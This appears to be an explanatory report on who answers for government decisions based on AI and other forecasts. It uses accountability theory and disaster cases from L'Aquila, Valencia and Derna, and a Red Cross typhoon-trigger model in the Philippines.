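# Who answers when governments act on AI forecasts and advice under weak governance

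## Forecasts, decisions and what accountability means

When a public authority acts, or declines to act, on a forecast, score or draft produced by artificial intelligence (AI), accountability concerns who must explain and justify the decision and bear its consequences. Governments relied on weather services, crop estimates and expert committees long before AI, and courts and parliaments have occasionally asked officials why they believed or ignored a prediction. Some of the most instructive cases therefore involve human forecasters or conventional weather models. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data instead of receiving them from a programmer, has made predictions cheaper to produce and given them to officials who previously had none. It has also added people between the data and the decision, many of whom work for companies or foreign institutions with no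 particular duty to the public concerned.

When poorer governments buy AI for their own internal work, they mostly buy it for forecasting and decision support. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to classify about 6.1 million public procurement contracts. It then examined contracts for AI used in internal government tasks, excluding tools that citizens use directly, such as tutoring programs. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, the most common purposes were decision support, geospatial intelligence (analysis of satellite images and maps) and early warning. The systems were overwhelmingly predictive, meaning that they estimated an unknown or future quantity rather than generating text or images. The sample is small for the poorest states, with 338 contracts from 19 low-income countries and 1,302 from 48 lower-middle-income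 ones, compared with 11,156 from 40 high-income countries. Contracts also exclude AI that governments get for free or that officials use through private chatbot accounts, so the count probably understates generative AI.

### Forecast, advice, decision

A forecast is a statement about a future event, and it is most useful when it includes a probability, such as a 30% chance that the river overtops its banks by Friday. A risk score gives a similar estimate for a person or place, for example how likely a municipality is to misuse public money. Advice recommends a course of action, such as evacuating the two lowest districts or auditing that municipality first. A decision commits public money or legal authority.

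Different people usually perform the three steps. A national weather service, a university group or a company runs the model. Technical staff in a disaster agency or a ministry turn its output into a recommendation. A minister, governor, mayor or caseworker with the legal power to decide then does so. The last step requires judging how bad a needless evacuation is compared with a flood that catches people at home, and no forecast contains that judgement.

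Software can combine the forecast and the decision. In an example from the World Bank's report, Kenya's judiciary uses an algorithm to match more than 10,000 court cases a year with more than 1,500 mediators, but court officers make every final assignment. Togo automated more of the process during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its cash programme scored every mobile phone subscriber in the country and sent aid by mobile money to those the model ranked poorest. No official reviewed each payment, so the decision that mattered was the earlier one to adopt the scoring rule.

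Scholars of public administration sort AI systems by whether they suggest, offload or supersede a human judgement. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, find this too coarse, because a system that "suggests" may produce a single number or several paragraphs of prose. The difference affects who can answer for a decision later, since an official who receives a number still has to work out reasons for acting on it. An official who signs a drafted memorandum is given the reasons and may have none to add when a judge asks.

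Disaster agencies often separate the steps in time by using a trigger, a threshold agreed in advance that releases money or action once a forecast passes it. Triggers are the usual way to organise anticipatory action, which is help that arrives before a predicted disaster strikes. Thompson and Gibbins (2026) explain in *Managing basis risks effectively* that agencies want triggers because confidence in a forecast normally grows as the event approaches, while the options for acting on it shrink. A cyclone often leaves only two or three days to act. Whoever sets the threshold, perhaps a year earlier in a meeting with donors, has therefore made much of the decision, and an inquiry that questions only the official on duty that week will miss them.

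### When acting on a forecast pays

The cost-loss rule is a standard way for forecast users to choose the threshold for acting. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting avoids if the event happens, and p the probability of the event. Acting costs C whether or not the event happens, while doing nothing leads to an average avoidable loss of p × L. Acting is therefore better on average when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

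Suppose that moving people and grain off a flood plain costs 2 million and avoids a loss of 10 million if a flood comes. The break-even probability is 2 divided by 10, or 20%. Suppose also that the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events with a stated probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. A government that acts on ten forecasts of 30% spends 20 million. On average three floods come, so it avoids 30 million of losses and ends 10 million ahead. It also has about seven false alarms, in which it moves everyone and no flood comes.

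Anyone who examines one of those seven occasions alone will see 2 million spent for no benefit, yet all seven decisions were right. Judging by outcomes can also mislead in the opposite direction. At a stated probability of 15%, ten evacuations would cost 20 million to avoid 15 million in losses, so the government does better not to evacuate. Yet over ten such forecasts there is about an 80% chance of at least one flood, and officials must then explain why they had a warning and did nothing. A forum that looks only at outcomes will punish good decisions of both kinds.

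Ten decisions are too few to judge by their results. With ten forecasts of 30%, there is roughly a one in seven chance that at most one flood comes, in which case the correct policy loses money. Over fifty such forecasts the chance of a net loss falls to about one in twenty-five, but few governors stay in office long enough to receive fifty flood warnings. It is fairer to judge officials by what they knew on the day, whether the forecasting system's record justified relying on it, and whether the threshold was sensible.

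Bad tests also change behaviour. If a false alarm and a missed event do equal damage to an official's career and nothing else counts, the official does best to act only when the forecast probability is above 50%. The official then ignores forecasts between 20% and 50%, even though the public would gain from action. If a missed event means prison, and so hurts the official nineteen times as much as a false alarm, the official's threshold drops to 5% and the public pays for many evacuations that are not worth their cost. The official's threshold matches the public's 20% only if a missed event hurts four times as much as a false alarm. That is the ratio between the net 8 million lost by not acting before a flood and the 2 million wasted on a false alarm.

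The rule simplifies a good deal. Evacuation rarely saves everything, and if it saves only 4 million of the 10, the threshold rises to 50%. People who have fled twice for nothing may stay at home the third time, a drawback of acting that doesn't appear in any budget. The rule also assumes that the probabilities are right, which they may not be if the model is wrong.

Erica Thompson and Gibbins surveyed 28 people who work on disaster forecasting and finance and interviewed six, a sample too small and informal for percentages. Several participants described having trouble explaining a trigger that had fired unnecessarily or had failed to fire. Thompson and Gibbins dislike the phrase "false alarm" because it suggests a malfunction. They point out that any early-action system based on imperfect forecasts will sometimes fire unnecessarily.

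### Actor, forum, consequences

Everyday speech mixes up responsibility, accountability and liability. Responsibility is a duty to decide or act, and the praise or blame a person deserves for how they did it. Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify conduct to a body that can question, judge and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay or suffer punishment for harm. The three often fall on the same party, but a state may owe compensation for a flood that no official could have prevented, and a minister may resign over the mistake of a subordinate they never met. An engineer abroad who chose a careless threshold may deserve much of the blame but never be contacted about it.

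Most of this literature uses the definition of accountability from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens was writing about the European Union and complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His narrow definition describes a relationship between an actor, who may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

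The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, a disciplinary measure or a criminal sentence, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. For Bovens, it is enough that consequences are possible, and that possibility distinguishes giving an account from providing information. The forum does not have to impose them itself. An audit office usually cannot force a ministry to do anything, but it can publish its findings, and parliament can then press the minister.

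Several admirable practices fail this test. A ministry that publishes its flood model's code and error rates online is transparent, and a future inquiry could use the material, but no particular body has to read it and nobody has to answer questions about it. Consulting villagers about where to set a trigger is participation, because it happens before the conduct and does not judge it. A model cannot be the actor because it has no obligations and nothing to lose, so a person or an organisation has to take that role and answer for its output.

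Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum for public bodies: political (from voters and parliaments to the press), legal (courts), administrative (such as auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen), professional (peers) and social (such as interest groups and associations of clients). Each asks different questions about the same event. After a botched evacuation, members of parliament want to know why the minister waited, auditors check how money was spent, a court compares what happened with the statute, and fellow meteorologists ask whether the forecast met professional standards. Bovens doubts that social forums often provide full accountability, since many can neither judge nor impose consequences. This matters to people harmed by a bad forecast, because a residents' committee or a charity may be the only forum they can reach.

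### Many hands and the nearest hand

A forum also has to find the right actor. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Two customary answers are to blame whoever sits at the top and to blame the whole organisation. Thompson argued that both distort the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and acted willingly. Bovens similarly finds it morally more adequate to judge each official by their actual contribution, although holding the organisation liable is convenient for courts and hierarchy is the normal route in politics. Judging individual contributions is slow, however, because policies pass through committees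 and desks until they become a mixture of what he calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

AI adds to the people who might be responsible when a government makes a mistake. The World Bank notes that they include the algorithm's developer, the vendor that sold it, the agency that bought it and the official who used it. Thompson's later essay, *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), suggests that responsibility is easier to assign if the failure is described narrowly. For example, no one person causes an oil spill, but identifiable people skip a particular safety check on a particular well. The essay also argues that executives can be responsible even if they did not foresee a subordinate's specific lapse, because some kinds of fault are so common that any competent official should anticipate them and take precautions. Similarly, a governor cannot know that a particular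 forecast is wrong, but can know that forecasts of its kind often are, and can ask for their track record before relying on them.

Even so, the harm in a great disaster exceeds the sum of what individuals did wrong. To cover the rest, Thompson proposes naming people in advance to oversee the organisation's design and answer for neglecting it. He faults the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to name individuals. Because it wrote of failures of imagination and management, its readers could not tell which offices needed redesign.

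Blame can also fall on too few people. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studied accidents with automated systems, calls this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In them, the operators nearest to the failure took the blame, which protected the reputation of the technical system, although they had limited control over what it did. A duty officer who forwards a bad forecast, or a caseworker who approves a bad score, is in the same position.

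### Whether AI leaves a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias made the more radical claim that nobody is to blame for some harms.

1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine somebody has that control. While the machine behaves as its manual describes, the operator has it; if the machine departs from the manual, the fault lies with the manufacturer.
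3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it runs, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict or control a particular piece of its behaviour.
4. For some of the harm that such machines do, therefore, nobody can justly bear responsibility.

Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, so the gap will widen. One of his examples, which is relevant to weak states, is a program that identifies lung cancer cells under the microscope, meant for places such as poor rural areas where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false positives in return. Matthias observes in a note that requiring a human expert to confirm each diagnosis would settle who is responsible, but the program exists because there is no such expert.

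The usual reply is that someone chose to deploy the machine. A health ministry that installs the cancer program knows it will frighten some healthy patients, and is responsible for taking that risk even though it could not have known which ones. Matthias partly accepts this in his notes, where he says that a seller may be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warning, and that society as a whole may decide a risky technology is worth its risks. Defenders of the gap can answer that responsibility for taking a risk differs from blame for a particular injury. If the ministry chose carefully, nobody did wrong, but the frightened patient was still harmed.

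The dispute is over whether blame requires foresight of the particular error or only of the kind of error. Dennis Thompson's treatment of ignorance supports the second view, as does ordinary practice with human staff. A hospital director who hires an untrained surgeon is still to blame for a patient's death, even if the director could not have foreseen which patient would die. On that view, most supposed gaps in responsibility disappear. The remaining cases, in which a careful choice still leads to harm, resemble the seven false alarms. Nobody deserves blame, but somebody can still explain the choice and the state can still compensate those harmed. Matthias himself notes that society already shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

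Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem of responsibility for AI into four gaps, including one in culpability and one in public accountability. The accountability gap can remain even when there is no culpability gap, as when an official is clearly at fault for relying on a score but nobody at the agency can tell the citizen why the score came out as it did.

The argument weakens further when AI only advises. Matthias wrote about machines that choose a course of action and carry it out without human intervention. A person who receives a forecast and remains free to reject it has the control that his first premise demands, and his premise about unpredictable learning no longer applies to the decision. Strictly speaking, then, an advisory system leaves no gap in blame. In practice, though, an official may have little freedom to reject the forecast, with two days to decide, no rival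 forecast, no training in the model and a superior who will want to know why anyone overruled the computer. People also tend to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, a habit known as automation bias. Such an official has formal control but little real control, and a forum will see the formal control. The more likely injustice with advisory AI is therefore the crumple zone, in which an official takes blame that belongs mostly to the people who chose the system and arranged the work around it.

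### What weak governance takes away

A state has weak governance when it lacks administrative capacity, independent forums or public trust, and many states lack more than one. Weak governance overlaps with poverty but is not the same thing. The World Bank sorted its contracts by income, but a poor country may have a vigorous supreme court, and a rich one may let a faulty system run for years.

An agency may be willing to explain a decision but lack the capacity to do so. It needs a record of what the model produced that day and who saw it, and staff who know how often the model has been wrong. In a World Bank survey of 24 lower-income governments, data quality and availability was a leading obstacle to using AI within government. The bank also concludes from experience that governments tend to deploy AI they cannot govern or sustain, and finds that this mismatch is greater in poorer settings.

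Independent forums ask the questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Van den Homberg, Gevaert and Georgiadou (2020), in *The Changing Face of Accountability in Humanitarianism*, applied Bovens's scheme to AI in disaster relief and found difficulties with both the actor and the forum. The actor now includes mapping and phone companies, volunteer networks, universities and space agencies as well as the relief organisation. The forum may be too weak to hold any of them to account, especially where human rights or data protection law is absent or weakly enforced. A foreign donor can partly fill this gap, because it can ask questions and withdraw its money. But the actors then answer to the donor, and the people who were or were not evacuated may never hear their explanation.

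Public trust determines whether people act on a warning, and whether people harmed by a decision think it worth complaining. False alarms erode that trust. Where people already suspect the state, an evacuation for a flood that never came looks like incompetence or a way to clear the land, and an honest explanation of the 20% threshold may persuade nobody. People who distrust the state may still trust the technology. The World Bank reports that citizens of developing countries are more willing than those of richer ones to use public services delivered through AI, which could leave them relying on a system whose owners they cannot question.

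The shortages make one another worse. A brave and independent court can summon the head of a disaster agency, but if the agency kept no copy of the forecast, the judges can assess the decision only by its outcome, the test that condemns seven sound decisions out of ten.

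## Officials and scientists tried over disaster warnings

Prosecutors in Italy, Spain and Libya have pursued officials over disasters that somebody had warned of or wrongly played down. None of the cases centred on an AI system. In L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, the forecast came from a group of earthquake experts, and in Valencia, on Spain's east coast, it came from the national weather service. In Derna, in eastern Libya, officials were charged mainly with neglecting two dams that a hydrologist had publicly called dangerous. Investigators in each country had to decide who should answer for the deaths, from the forecaster up to the minister.

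### L'Aquila, 2009

A long series of small earthquakes began around L'Aquila in October 2008. More than 100 struck in March 2009, walls cracked, and schools often closed as a precaution. Giampaolo Giuliani, an amateur seismologist, claimed that radon gas escaping from the ground could reveal an imminent earthquake, but mainstream science does not accept this method. On 30 March the regional civil protection office announced that it foresaw no more shocks, and a magnitude 4.1 earthquake followed that afternoon.

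*Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) reconstructs what happened next from more than 1,100 pages of court documents. Guido Bertolaso, head of Italy's Department of Civil Protection, phoned the regional councillor responsible for emergencies and scolded her, because nobody can promise that an earthquake will not come. He told her he was sending the country's best seismologists to L'Aquila as "more of a media move". He said they would explain that a hundred small shocks release energy and so prevent a big one, a theory that seismologists reject. Investigators had a recording of the call, which came out during the trial (Rosen, 2014).

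The experts met for an hour on the evening of 31 March. They agreed that nobody can predict earthquakes and that stronger shocks were unlikely. In the minutes, which the news site Blitz Quotidiano published, they called an early repeat of the city's 1703 earthquake "improbable". Franco Barberi, the volcanologist who chaired the meeting, added that a big earthquake would come sooner or later and that the only defence was stronger buildings and better planning. The councillor thanked them for statements that would let her reassure the public.

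Earlier that day Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, had told a local television station that scientists had confirmed there was no danger because the shocks kept discharging energy, and that a glass of Montepulciano was better than worrying. Broadcasters used this interview instead of the press conference that followed the meeting. According to *Lessons Learned from L'Aquila Trial for Scientists' Communication*, at least two television stations and a newspaper presented the interview the next morning as the scientists' own announcement.

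The earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people. Relatives testified that some of the dead used to go outdoors after a tremor but had stayed in bed because of the reassurance. Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths, alleging that they had assessed the risk carelessly and given the public incomplete and contradictory information. The prosecutors did not accuse anyone of failing to predict the earthquake.

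On 22 October 2012, after 31 days of hearings, Judge Marco Billi sentenced all seven to six years in prison and held them and the state liable for compensation. Physics World reported that, in his 943 pages of reasons, he found they had taken a "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation" ordered by Bertolaso. Besides the recorded call, he had evidence that Barberi and another of the experts had each phoned Bertolaso after the meeting to report that it "went as instructed". Nobody had taped the meeting, and its formal minutes are dated the day of the earthquake, but nobody at the trial challenged their accuracy.

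The appeal court cleared the six scientists on 10 November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, which Blitz Quotidiano reported as suspended. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014) adds that the judges acquitted him over 16 deaths but not over the other 13. *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, from Italy's geophysics institute INGV, records that the Court of Cassation, the country's highest criminal court, made the six acquittals final on 20 November 2015. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction.

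The Court of Cassation's published reasons separate assessing a risk from telling the public about it. In *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico*, a debate on the judgment by Amato, Amato and colleagues (2017), the criminal law scholar Domenico Notaro explains the distinction. The court refused to prescribe a method for scientists who assess a hazard, because fixed rules would restrict inquiry too tightly. It also refused to make experts assume the worst imaginable scenario, as it had done in a 2010 judgment on the deadly landslides at Sarno. The judges reasoned that such a rule would make risk assessment unnecessary, because the precaution would already be settled.

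The court judged public communication by a different standard, comparing De Bernardinis with a conscientious senior civil protection official whose job is to inform people about earthquakes. In a city with a known seismic history and months of shocks, such an official could foresee that a promise of safety would make residents drop their precautions. The cost-loss rule helps explain why dropping them mattered even if the scientists were right that a large earthquake was unlikely. A small probability would rarely justify emptying a city for weeks, but it can easily justify walking outside after a tremor, which takes almost no effort.

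To convict someone of manslaughter over something they said, a court must also find that the words changed what the victims did. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, contrasts two ways the judges approached this. Billi relied on the theory of social representations, a social psychology account of how groups come to share beliefs, while the appeal court relied on generalisations from common experience. Notaro doubts that either kind of psychological link is firm enough for a criminal conviction. He also objects that if the experts could not foresee the earthquake, an official who was not a scientist could hardly have foreseen the deaths.

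The objection carries weight against a manslaughter charge, which is about deaths, but it does less to excuse De Bernardinis's conduct. Before the scientists had met to discuss the matter, he told the public what the scientific community had confirmed. The moral crumple zone doesn't describe his position well either, since he had full control over his own words. His superior, Bertolaso, had proposed the reassuring theory the day before, but a court in L'Aquila acquitted him in a separate trial in 2016.

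The Italian distinction would probably place the supplier of an accurate AI forecast with the scientists, and the official who turned it into a promise on the other side. The distinction is less helpful when an expert gives a sound assessment and then watches an official misreport it. Imperiale and Vanclay also think the commentary on the trial missed a larger failure. Their interviewees described a city with no civil protection plan, and nobody at the meeting asked the regional agency's technical head, who was present, about preparedness.

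### Valencia, 2024

Forecasters warned Valencia of the danger in time. On 29 October 2024 AEMET, the Spanish weather service, issued a red warning, its highest level, before eight in the morning, and the University of Valencia had already cancelled the day's classes. Around midday the region's president, Carlos Mazón, said publicly that the storm would weaken by about 18:00. Spain's regions run civil protection, so his government had to decide whether to send an alert to every mobile phone in the area. Its emergency committee, Cecopi, met at 17:00, and the alert went out at 20:11, after floodwater had swept through towns south of the city of Valencia. About 230 people died in the province.

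Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, a judge in the flooded town of Catarroja, is leading the criminal investigation, in which a Spanish judge gathers evidence before any trial. She is investigating Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister in charge of emergencies, and Pradas's deputy, Emilio Argüeso. In her order of 4 September 2026, as reported in El Periódico's *La jueza de la dana cree que la "tesis exculpatoria" de Mazón* (2026), she wrote that the committee had delayed the alert with absurd legal arguments about confining people to their homes. She wrote that it had also failed to use other means of warning people, many of whom lived where no rain was falling.

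She cannot investigate Mazón because he is still a member of the regional parliament, and only the region's high court can investigate its members. The high court declined to do so on 16 March 2026 (date from El Plural's *La Fiscalía estudia si Mazón cometió un delito de falso testimonio*, 2026). Mazón spent much of that afternoon at a restaurant lunch, but the court reasoned that his absence could not be a crime because he had no legal duty to protect the public in the emergency. That duty lay with Pradas, who chaired the committee.

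That ruling complicates the search for evidence about whether Mazón's office delayed the alert. El Periódico's *La estrategia de Mazón* (2026) reports that in October 2025 a higher court barred Ruiz Tobarra from aiming inquiries directly at the president, but said she need not abandon an inquiry merely because it might strengthen a case against him. She asked Meta, which owns WhatsApp, to recover the deleted messages of Mazón's chief of staff, but they could not be recovered. Other messages survived, and Público's *La jueza de la DANA cita a declarar como testigo al vicepresidente* (2026) reported in July that she had summoned a regional vice-president to explain what he posted in the cabinet's WhatsApp group on the day of the flood. The Socialist party, which opposes Mazón, had requested the summons as a "popular accuser", a role in which Spanish law lets people and organisations join a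 prosecution even if they were not harmed themselves.

In September 2026 Mazón's lawyer submitted 66 pages arguing that any delay attributable to Mazón began only at 20:00. The lawyer also reviewed 42 deaths and argued that the alert would have saved few of those people in any case, because it advised against travelling but did not tell anyone to move to an upper floor. Ruiz Tobarra replied that this argument, if sound, incriminated Pradas, who had authorised the message. As in L'Aquila, the judge has to establish what people would have done differently, here if they had received a warning that was never sent.

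Political consequences came sooner than legal ones. Mazón removed Pradas within a month of the flood and resigned as president in November 2025, but he kept his seat and the special legal status that comes with it. By September 2026 prosecutors were considering whether he had lied to a committee of the national parliament. *Mazón, de nou sota els focus per la dana* (Ferrer, 2026) reports that he returned to parliament that month and that the judge extended her investigation until April. Nobody had stood trial by the second anniversary, and *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat* (Marco, 2026) describes Mazón as a kind of "potential suspect" who has joined the case as a party.

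### Derna, 2023

In 2021 Libya's Audit Bureau reported that nobody had maintained the two dams in the valley above Derna, although the state had set aside more than $2 million for the work in 2012 and 2013. The following year Abdelwanis Ashoor, a hydrologist at Omar Al-Mukhtar University in eastern Libya, published a paper warning that a large flood would be catastrophic for the people of the valley and the city. The state therefore had a scientific forecast and an auditor's finding. Under Bovens's scheme, a parliament or ministry should take up an account like the auditor's. The dams were still in disrepair when Storm Daniel arrived on 10 September 2023.

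The dams burst that night. *Libya presses on rebuilding flood-ravaged Derna but the trauma lingers* (Agence France-Presse, in Gulf Times, 2026) puts the deaths at almost 4,000, while the World Health Organization counted more than 4,300 across eastern Libya. Thousands more went missing. Libya's meteorological centre had emailed the authorities a warning of extreme weather about three days ahead, but the warning did not cover the dams. Petteri Taalas, then head of the World Meteorological Organization, said that a normally functioning weather service would have made evacuation possible and prevented most of the deaths. Residents said that some people were told to leave that night and others to stay at home.

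Rival governments in the east and west have divided Libya for much of the time since the 2011 uprising, and still did in June 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Libyan warlord convicted over abuses at detention center, officials say* (WTOP News, 2026). Derna is in the east, where the military commander Khalifa Haftar holds power, while the western government in Tripoli has more control over the state's money. Each side could therefore say that the other should have repaired the dams.

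Prosecutors acted quickly after the dams in Derna, Libya, collapsed. TRT World's *Maintenance neglect found in Libya's Derna dam collapse* reported that they found maintenance of the dams had been neglected and there was no warning system. They detained 14 people, including the mayor and officials of the dam and water authorities, and sought two suspects who had fled abroad. In July 2024 a court convicted 12 officials, sentenced them to between nine and 27 years in prison, and acquitted four others. These sentences were far heavier than any in L'Aquila. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *3 أعوام على «دانيال»... درنة الليبية تتعافى وأسر ما زالت تنتظر حقوقها*, the Supreme Court later quashed the verdicts, and a court in Benghazi has been retrying the case since October 2025. In August 2026, nearly three years after the flood, that court adjourned until 4 October without a final judgment.

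The Libyan defendants ran the dams, the water agencies and the city. No leader of either of Libya's governments was among them, and the prosecutors' findings about maintenance and equipment did not settle who should have ordered an evacuation. A lawyer for the victims told Asharq Al-Awsat that the negligence of successive governments was to blame, which makes this a problem of many hands across several regimes. In Italy a judge could listen to a recording of the head of civil protection planning the public message, and in Spain the judge at least knows which messages are missing. The Libyan prosecutors could show what nobody had repaired more easily than who had known of the danger that night and kept quiet.

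Libya's press and civil courts were also weaker. After residents protested in September 2023, the eastern authorities told journalists to leave Derna, whereas Spanish reporters spent a year pressing Mazón about his lunch on the day of the floods. In L'Aquila, the municipality and 67 individuals joined the legal action, and the state became a defendant. The victims' lawyer in Derna said Libyan courts had rejected compensation claims, and one bereaved man said other families had won rulings that nobody enforced.

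Help has come instead from a reconstruction fund led by Belqasem Haftar, the commander's son, which has given out 2,500 free homes since the spring of 2026. People who say it wrongly left them out can complain to a committee of Derna's chief public prosecutor and its security director. But a family still waiting for a home has good reason not to ask in public what the eastern authorities knew in 2023.

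### Whether trials silence advisers

After the 2012 verdict in L'Aquila, critics predicted that experts would stop talking. Science in the net's *Convicted for poor science communication* argued that the judgment could have perverse effects on citizens' access to full scientific information. Fear of prison makes advisers quicker to warn, just as it makes officials quicker to act, but advisers who can refuse to serve may find that safer still.

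Some people behaved as the critics predicted. Luciano Maiani, the physicist who then chaired Italy's Major Risks Commission, offered his resignation the day after the verdict. Three months later, authorities in Garfagnana, a valley in Tuscany, urged residents to spend the night outdoors because of a possible strong earthquake, and none came. This is weak evidence, though. Garfagnana has a real earthquake risk, and one night outdoors may have been worth the disruption whatever the officials' motives.

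The final L'Aquila rulings also removed much of the reason for fear, since an expert who accurately describes an event as unlikely but possible would have little to worry about under the Court of Cassation's reasoning. Yet the six scientists lived under a six-year sentence for two years and waited another year for the final ruling. A seismologist invited to join a government committee may give more weight to those three years than to the outcome. Notaro adds that the court still allowed officials' fault to rest on uncertain warning signs, which he thinks pushes them towards extreme caution.

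Saying nothing can also lead to prosecution, at least for people with a duty to act. The Valencia investigation concerns a late warning. In February 2026, an appeal court in Perugia gave two-year sentences to three former regional officials over the 2017 avalanche that destroyed the Hotel Rigopiano, in the same Italian region as L'Aquila, and killed 29 people. According to the prosecutor quoted in Avvenire's *Rigopiano, appello bis* (2026), this was the first time judges had recognised a public administration's inertia in such a tragedy. The ruling is not final, as Perugia's prosecutor general appealed against it in October (Caldi, *RIGOPIANO*, 2026).

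Punishment is most likely to silence outside experts, because they can decline to serve, and least likely to silence officials, because they can also be punished for failing to act. A country with many seismologists can replace those who decline, but a country where only a few people understand its dams would lose far more if one of them decided that publishing was too risky.

Some ways of holding advisers to account depend less on a disaster happening. Three days after the L'Aquila verdict, a speaker at a hearing of Italy's Camera dei Deputati (2012) urged politicians not to wait for the final judgment before examining how the expert commission and the civil protection service worked together. Notaro proposes offences or administrative penalties for breaking defined procedures, whether or not anyone dies, so that courts would not have to establish why a particular victim stayed indoors.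 He also suggests that experts write a short record of their method, the information they used and how far scientists disagree. He concedes that the paperwork would be a nuisance, but thinks it would let others check the experts' work and reassure the officials who have to act on it.

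## The Philippines: a typhoon model that releases money and a law on acting early

Courts in Italy, Spain and Libya had to work out, after people had died, who should have acted on a warning. In the Philippines, which gets about 20 typhoons and storms a year, first the Red Cross and then the national government tried to settle parts of that question in advance. The Red Cross trained a machine-learning model whose predictions could trigger the release of relief money before a typhoon landed. The Congress of the Philippines' *Republic Act No. 12287* (2025) lets the president and local leaders such as governors and mayors declare an emergency based on a forecast.

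### How the model chose where to act

The international Red Cross has an emergency fund that traditionally pays for relief after a disaster. Since 2008 it has developed forecast-based financing, which lets a national Red Cross society draw on the fund before a disaster if it has an approved Early Action Protocol. The protocol sets out the forecasts to use, the danger level that releases the money, the early actions, the number of households to reach and the agencies responsible. The Philippine protocol for typhoons was approved in November 2019, and Typhoon Kammuri triggered it the next month.

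Van den Homberg and colleagues describe the model as it stood in mid-2020. Marc van den Homberg led research at 510, the Netherlands Red Cross data team that built the model, so the account comes partly from its builders, though it is fairly candid.

1. The developers collected records of 27 past typhoons and of how many houses each had completely destroyed, municipality by municipality.
2. They added about 40 predictors. Some describe the storm (wind speed, track and rainfall) and some the terrain. Others describe the people and houses in its path, including population density, roof and wall materials, the share of residents under five or over sixty, and a poverty index.
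3. From this history the model learned to sort municipalities into two groups, according to whether they would lose more or less than 10% of their houses.
4. When a new typhoon approached, the model combined the weather forecast with the stored data and selected the municipalities. No person chose them.
5. If the predicted impact reached the danger level in the protocol, the fund released money for early action.
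6. Within each municipality, a committee of local people settled which households would get help. It is called a barangay validation committee, after the smallest unit of Philippine local government. Some of this work took place before any storm and some in the days before landfall.

People therefore had a say in choosing recipients, but the model alone chose the municipalities. A family in a municipality the model had not selected had no committee to persuade, however flimsy its house.

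People had still made the choices that determined which municipalities the model would pick. The 10% line, for example, is a share of houses, which favours small places. A town of 5,000 houses that expects to lose 600 qualifies, while a city of 100,000 houses that expects to lose 9,000 does not. A charity might defend this by pointing out that a city has more resources of its own, but who deserves help first is a judgement that weather data cannot settle.

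The developers also preferred a model that predicted damage where none occurred to one that missed real damage. Under the cost-loss rule, this is sensible if the losses from a missed typhoon are much larger than the cost of distributing cash or roofing materials needlessly, as they probably are. But van den Homberg and colleagues do not report how many false alarms the designers would accept to avoid one miss. Without that figure, a reviewer could not easily tell whether a run of false alarms meant the model was failing or working as designed.

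The model was trained on data from only 27 typhoons. Each struck many municipalities, so there were far more than 27 examples, but the model would have to extrapolate for a typhoon unlike any of them. The developers had no municipal data for some kinds of vulnerability and used substitutes, such as counting households that occupied a plot rent-free as a sign of informal settlement. They also treated houses and population as the same for every typhoon, so the model does not account for recent damage, such as roofs lost in a storm the week before.

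During the model's design, staff of the German and Philippine Red Cross compared its predictions with their field experience, and in many cases the developers refined it as a result. This was real human oversight, but on the day of a forecast, staff who knew a municipality well had no say in whether the model selected it.

### Who answered to whom

Van den Homberg and colleagues call the arrangement a problem of many hands. They hold 510's developers primarily accountable for the design choices, but 510 was working under contract for the German Red Cross, and both the German and Philippine Red Cross took part in the critical decisions. A technical working group had a smaller influence. It included the weather service, the Office of Civil Defense (the government's disaster agency), the departments of agriculture and social welfare, United Nations agencies and charities such as Oxfam. The group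 was the main meeting of the people expected to rely on the model, but 510, whose staff understood the model best, was not a member.

The Commission on Audit, which examines Philippine public spending, did belong. Its presence may have reassured officials who feared being audited for spending money on a storm that never came. But an auditor who helps design a trigger is in a weaker position to criticise it afterwards.

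| Forum | Who answered to it | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross validation committee | German and Philippine Red Cross; 510 for the model | Approve or reject the protocol; ask for revisions after it was used |
| Peer reviewers at a UN data centre and at journals | 510 | Criticise the model |
| Donors, such as the German Federal Foreign Office | Red Cross societies | Require evaluations; withdraw funding |
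| Philippine government | Nobody, as far as the model was concerned | Nothing formal while it did not use the model |
| People in the typhoon's path | Nobody directly | Give feedback to evaluators; stop trusting the Red Cross |

The validation committee came closest to a forum in Bovens's sense. Its members came from the international Red Cross federation, the movement's Climate Centre and national societies that already used forecast-based financing. The model could release money from the fund only if the committee approved a protocol. The committee asked for minor changes to the Philippine protocol and approved it for two years, after which the society had to update it and apply again. The committee also asked each time whether a simpler rule could replace the model.

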